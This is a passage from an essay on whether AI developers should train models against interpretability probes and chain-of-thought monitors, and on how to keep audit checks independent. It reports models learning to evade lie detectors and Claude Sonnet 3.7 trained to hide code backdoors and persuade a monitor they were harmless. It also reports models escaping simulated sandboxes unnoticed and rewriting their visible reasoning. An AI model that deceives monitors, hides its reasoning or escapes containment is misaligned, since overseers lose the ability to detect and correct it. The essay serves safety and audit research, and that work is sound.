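John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, also puts behaviour and internals in the same category, but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), Wentworth objects even to training on outputs, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. He would prefer to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write a goal into it directly. In the post's view, this approach is intractable, and current training has worked moderately well.

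Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project takes a position in between. He sees no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on written reasoning, because good behaviour in training is only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. But he thinks developers must keep at least one check out of training, along with anything remotely similar to it, and he would prefer that check to be the chain of thought. He and Nanda agree that reasoning in human language is valuable. Both contributed to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which describes it as a unique opportunity for AI safety.

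Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, explains why internals might deserve more protection from training than behaviour does. Activations produce the written reasoning, which shapes the behaviour. If developers train on behaviour, an auditor can still check the reasoning and the activations. If they train on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the auditor has no earlier stage to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, so if linear probes stop working, non-linear probes or activation oracles might still work.

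Schoen and Nanda also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen expects AI companies to use any profitable technique until someone shows that it teaches models to hide things, but thinks the companies should first have to show that it doesn't. Nanda thinks outsiders could easily test for this harm, but he would also want proof that the damaged tool had been useful. For an audit, Schoen's standard makes more sense, because an auditor who doesn't know whether training has damaged a tool can't say how much evidence a pass provides.

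Nanda's doubt about usefulness is harder to answer. In February 2026, he did not trust any existing lie detector, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its reports on new models experimental. If a tool can't distinguish good models from bad ones, there is nothing to protect by keeping it out of training. The CHIVE results partly support him, since three interpretability tools did not improve predictions of how models would respond to edited prompts.

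### When training is likely to defeat the tool

Nanda thinks the risk depends on what else the model could learn, because training usually finds the easiest way to reduce the loss. The tool has to be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if there is also an honest way to do well, the tool only has to be harder to defeat than the honest way is to learn. For example, a model can avoid inventing facts by admitting that it doesn't know, which is fairly easy to learn. But a model has no honest option if it is rewarded only for the behaviour that a probe detects.

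The strength of the detector matters too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which the research organisation FAR used a lie detector to help choose the answers that a model learned to prefer. When models were trained with reinforcement learning and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, they learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80%, or when training kept them close to an honest original model.

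Nanda worries more about training against a probe that is repeatedly refitted, for example every 100 steps, than about training against a frozen one. A frozen probe may stop working, but an auditor can probably fit another. Repeated refitting trains the model against whatever a new probe would find, so the model may end up with activations that no probe can read. A commenter objects that if a model has once changed its activations in a way that a new linear probe can still read, it will probably do the same again, so another round of refitting is no riskier than the last.

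The evidence so far favours the commenter. The earlier experiment updated its probes at every training step, and a new linear probe still worked afterwards. This doesn't rule out Nanda's concern, because longer training might have a different effect.

By July 2026, some defenders of training on a model's internals supported it only if honest behaviour was easy to learn, no gradient passed through the probe, and developers kept other checks that didn't fail in the same cases. They considered probes safer to train on than written reasoning, because an auditor can fit new probes on different examples or at different layers. A monitor that reads only the text can't recover reasoning that the model has stopped writing down.

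### Keeping the reward away from what it reads

Byrnes defends a different design, which he bases on the human brain. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, even though they see and hear nothing. He infers that the brain's reward system can read beliefs, which makes it a kind of interpretability tool used in training. It doesn't destroy itself, he argues, because beliefs and desires learn from different signals. In a simplified version,

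value of a plan = w · b

Here b is a list of numbers representing what the person believes about the plan, and w is a list of weights representing what the person wants. Rewards change w, while errors in predicting the world change b. Wanting a friend to be well therefore doesn't directly produce the belief that the friend is well, so the reward system keeps receiving an accurate signal.

Byrnes later added the correction that the reward can reinforce undetected deceptive plans that arise by chance, though it doesn't create them. As an invented example, suppose an honest plan earns 2 points, a deceptive plan earns 3, and a probe deducts 2 whenever it detects deception. Detected deception earns only 1 point, so the system learns to be honest. But if the system happens to produce a deceptive plan that the probe misses, that plan earns 3 points, and the system will repeat it.

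Language models have no known division of this kind, and training normally changes all their weights at once. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests gradient routing, which limits the weights that each training signal can change. But the commenter says it isn't clear that separate weights for beliefs and desires exist, or that developers could create them without making the model worse. Running a probe on a frozen copy, as Prasad and colleagues did, achieves part of the aim because it keeps the probe's reading stable, but the activations of the model in training can still change.

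Concept bottleneck models trained sequentially or independently come closer to Byrnes's design, because the loss on the final answer never changes the concept predictor. On the knee X-rays, they leaked much less than jointly trained models, which supports Byrnes's reasoning. But sequentially trained models still leaked on the odd-and-even digits task, so separating the two signals reduces the problem without eliminating it. Interchange intervention training doesn't separate the signals, because its loss directly changes the weights that produce the aligned activations.

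### The dispute over Goodfire

Much of the public argument has been about Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*. Goodfire has also proposed splitting a training gradient into parts with human-readable meanings and applying only the parts that developers want. For example, a gradient might split into

gradient = part that improves coding + part that increases flattery + unexplained remainder

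Dropping the middle part would keep the model from learning that kind of flattery without penalising it for flattery, so training would be less likely to teach the model to hide it. Critics reply that the model could still learn flattery from the remaining parts. The method would be safe only if people could interpret every part correctly, which they can't.

In February 2026, critics also objected to what they believed was Goodfire's business plan, to charge leading AI companies for help training on internals. Nanda doubted that this was the plan, since there were only about five potential customers and he did not expect any to pay more than about $25 million for methods they could rediscover. The critic he was answering could not see how else investors expected Goodfire to make more than $1.2 billion in profit.

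Later events have made the concern more concrete. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors in November 2026. Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Neither report means that OpenAI trains its models on Goodfire's tools. If it did, Goodfire's readings of those models would be much weaker evidence, even if its assessors were honest.

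### How far does the test-set comparison go?

People who want to reserve interpretability for audits often compare it to a held-out test set, the examples that developers keep out of training to measure how well a model handles new ones. The comparison fits in one important respect, because a good result on either is weaker evidence once developers have trained the model to achieve it.

An example by Matt MacDermott, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to get around it. If the developer adds the test to the loss, every model passes, and only 10% of them are aligned. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the proportion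 of passing models that are aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Discarding models is expensive. Only 18% of attempts pass, so the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get one passing model, and half of the passing models are still misaligned. The calculation also assumes that the developer doesn't learn from the failures. A developer who studies which ideas pass and tries more like them may be selecting for ideas that help misaligned models pass the test.

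The comparison is imperfect because training can't change the right answer to a test example. The answer to the example grid is 8 however the network is trained, so the answer key stays correct even if the test set is contaminated. An interpretability tool only estimates whether a network has some property, and it may give wrong readings if training changes how the network represents that property.

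Test examples are also easier to replace than interpretability tools. A researcher can assemble thousands of new digit-pointer grids in seconds, but an auditor can't produce a new kind of tool on demand. And the existing tools may fail together, as the language-model judges largely did in the study by Wong and colleagues.

The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect, because developers can often repair a damaged probe by refitting it, whereas they can't reliably make a network forget a test set. It can also be too optimistic, because ordinary training can damage a probe that nobody trained against, so even a carefully reserved check needs testing before anyone relies on it.

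### How many checks should a developer use up?

Kokotajlo's rule requires developers to reserve at least one check, but doesn't specify how many they can safely train on. An example with invented figures shows what this depends on. Suppose a developer has four checks, and half of its networks would be faithful to their explanations without training on any of them. All faithful networks pass every check, and each check catches 80% of unfaithful ones. Of the networks that a check would have caught, training on it makes half faithful and teaches the other half to evade it. The auditor then approves only networks that pass all the remaining checks.

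The checks' errors may be independent or shared. If they are shared, an unfaithful network that passes one check has an 80% chance of passing each of the others.

| Checks used in training | Faithful before the audit (independent errors) | Approved but unfaithful (independent errors) | Faithful before the audit (shared errors) | Approved but unfaithful (shared errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 9% |
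| 1 | 70% | 0.3% | 70% | 18% |
| 2 | 82% | 0.9% | 73% | 19% |
| 3 | 89% | 2.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 6.5% | 78% | 22% |

The "approved but unfaithful" columns give the percentage of approved networks that are unfaithful. When the checks' errors are independent, training on one check is worthwhile because many more networks are faithful and the auditor's approval is almost as reliable as before. Training on the last check reduces that reliability the most. When the checks share errors, training on even one doubles the proportion of approved networks that are unfaithful, and the three reserved checks do little to prevent it. Mowshowitz's strict rule therefore makes more sense when checks share errors, and Kokotajlo's more permissive rule works better when they don't.

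Training on several checks at once may also work better than the table implies. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code while evading monitors. When training used only a monitor that read the finished code, the model used its reasoning to plan more sophisticated backdoors. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When training used both monitors, the model could not use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

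The post suggests that, with enough variety, developers might even train on every check they have. That could be a reasonable way to produce a good model, but an auditor would then have to trust the method instead of testing the result.

### Rules that developers and auditors could follow

Reserving a tool for audits is the most direct way to keep a check independent, but in the table, a reserved check is valuable only if it catches networks that evade the check used in training. Developers could estimate this on practice models before choosing which tool to reserve. They also have to decide what to do when a model fails the reserved check. If they keep adjusting the training until a model passes, they have started to train on the check. Returning to a much earlier stage of training after a failure would reduce this problem, but it would cost more.

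Developers can also save a copy of the model before they train it on an explanation or a probe, and let the auditor examine that copy. If the copy has a secret loyalty, the finished model may have the same loyalty in a form that is harder to detect. Finding no secret loyalty in the copy reveals less about the finished model, which may have developed new behaviors since the copy was saved. The auditor can also use the copy as a baseline for judging the finished model's conformity score.

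If the explanation is part of the loss from the start, there is no earlier copy of the model trained without it, so developers would have to train a second network. That is cheap for a digit-pointer network but very expensive for a leading language model. Training on the explanation last would avoid the expense. It would also prevent later training for other abilities from bringing back bad behavior in a form that the tool misses.

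A record of what the training optimised lets an auditor judge how much the other results are worth, though it adds no evidence of its own. It should list every score that entered the loss or the reward, whether gradients passed through each one, who labelled the examples, and which scores influenced the choice of alignment or the decision to stop. The record should come from the training code itself. A statement of the developers' intentions isn't enough, since both Anthropic and OpenAI trained on written reasoning by accident.

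Auditors have begun to get this kind of access. Under the November agreements, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, will receive copies of OpenAI's models from different stages of training, some of the training data, and records of interventions in training. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to withhold confidential information, but not to withhold a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

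Auditors should also settle the terms of the audit before training begins. Otherwise, an auditor may choose a tool or pass mark after seeing which ones make the model look good or bad. But a developer who knows the plan can train towards it, so the auditor could leave the plan with a third party until training ends. A good plan would specify the claim, the permitted interventions and the pass mark, but let the auditor choose individual tests along the way, because the best interventions for separating two descriptions depend on earlier results, as they did in the coloured-digit experiments.

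Of these four rules, keeping a record is the easiest to justify, because it takes little effort and remains useful if developers break the others. But it can't replace a reserved check. If developers used every available tool in training, even a perfect record would show the auditor only that none of the results is independent.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

The choice of what to reserve matters more now because the chain of thought, Kokotajlo's preferred candidate, is becoming less reliable. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that people's ability to oversee AI systems could erode. That December, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make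 AI systems monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

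In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor watched only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

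OpenAI's own tests support this conclusion. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI asked its models to alter their written reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra may not use this ability to hide anything, and it produced about half as many serious warning signs as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But because it could, its innocent-looking reasoning gives auditors weaker evidence of good behaviour.

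These changes can happen even if no one trained on the reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read, whatever its developers rewarded. Keeping the chain of thought out of training is still worthwhile, but that alone won't preserve it as a check.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team expects that reading models' outputs and reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, which makes developing monitors that read activations more urgent. OpenAI is also investigating such monitors.

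This weakens part of Nanda's argument. In February he could say that interpretability was not yet an important part of audits, so training on it risked little. If companies come to depend on activations because they can no longer learn enough from the reasoning, training on activations could make their best remaining check unreliable. His other doubt, about whether interpretability works, still stands, because needing a tool isn't evidence that it works.

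Auditors may also get more tools. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire announced that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. In early checks of one model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neurons' positive and negative responses each seemed to have one main function. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the announcement important but overstated, and does not think it means that interpretability will soon be solved. If the finding holds up, auditors will have another source of post-hoc evidence, because nobody trained these networks to have readable neurons. That evidence would become less independent if developers began rewarding networks for readable neurons.
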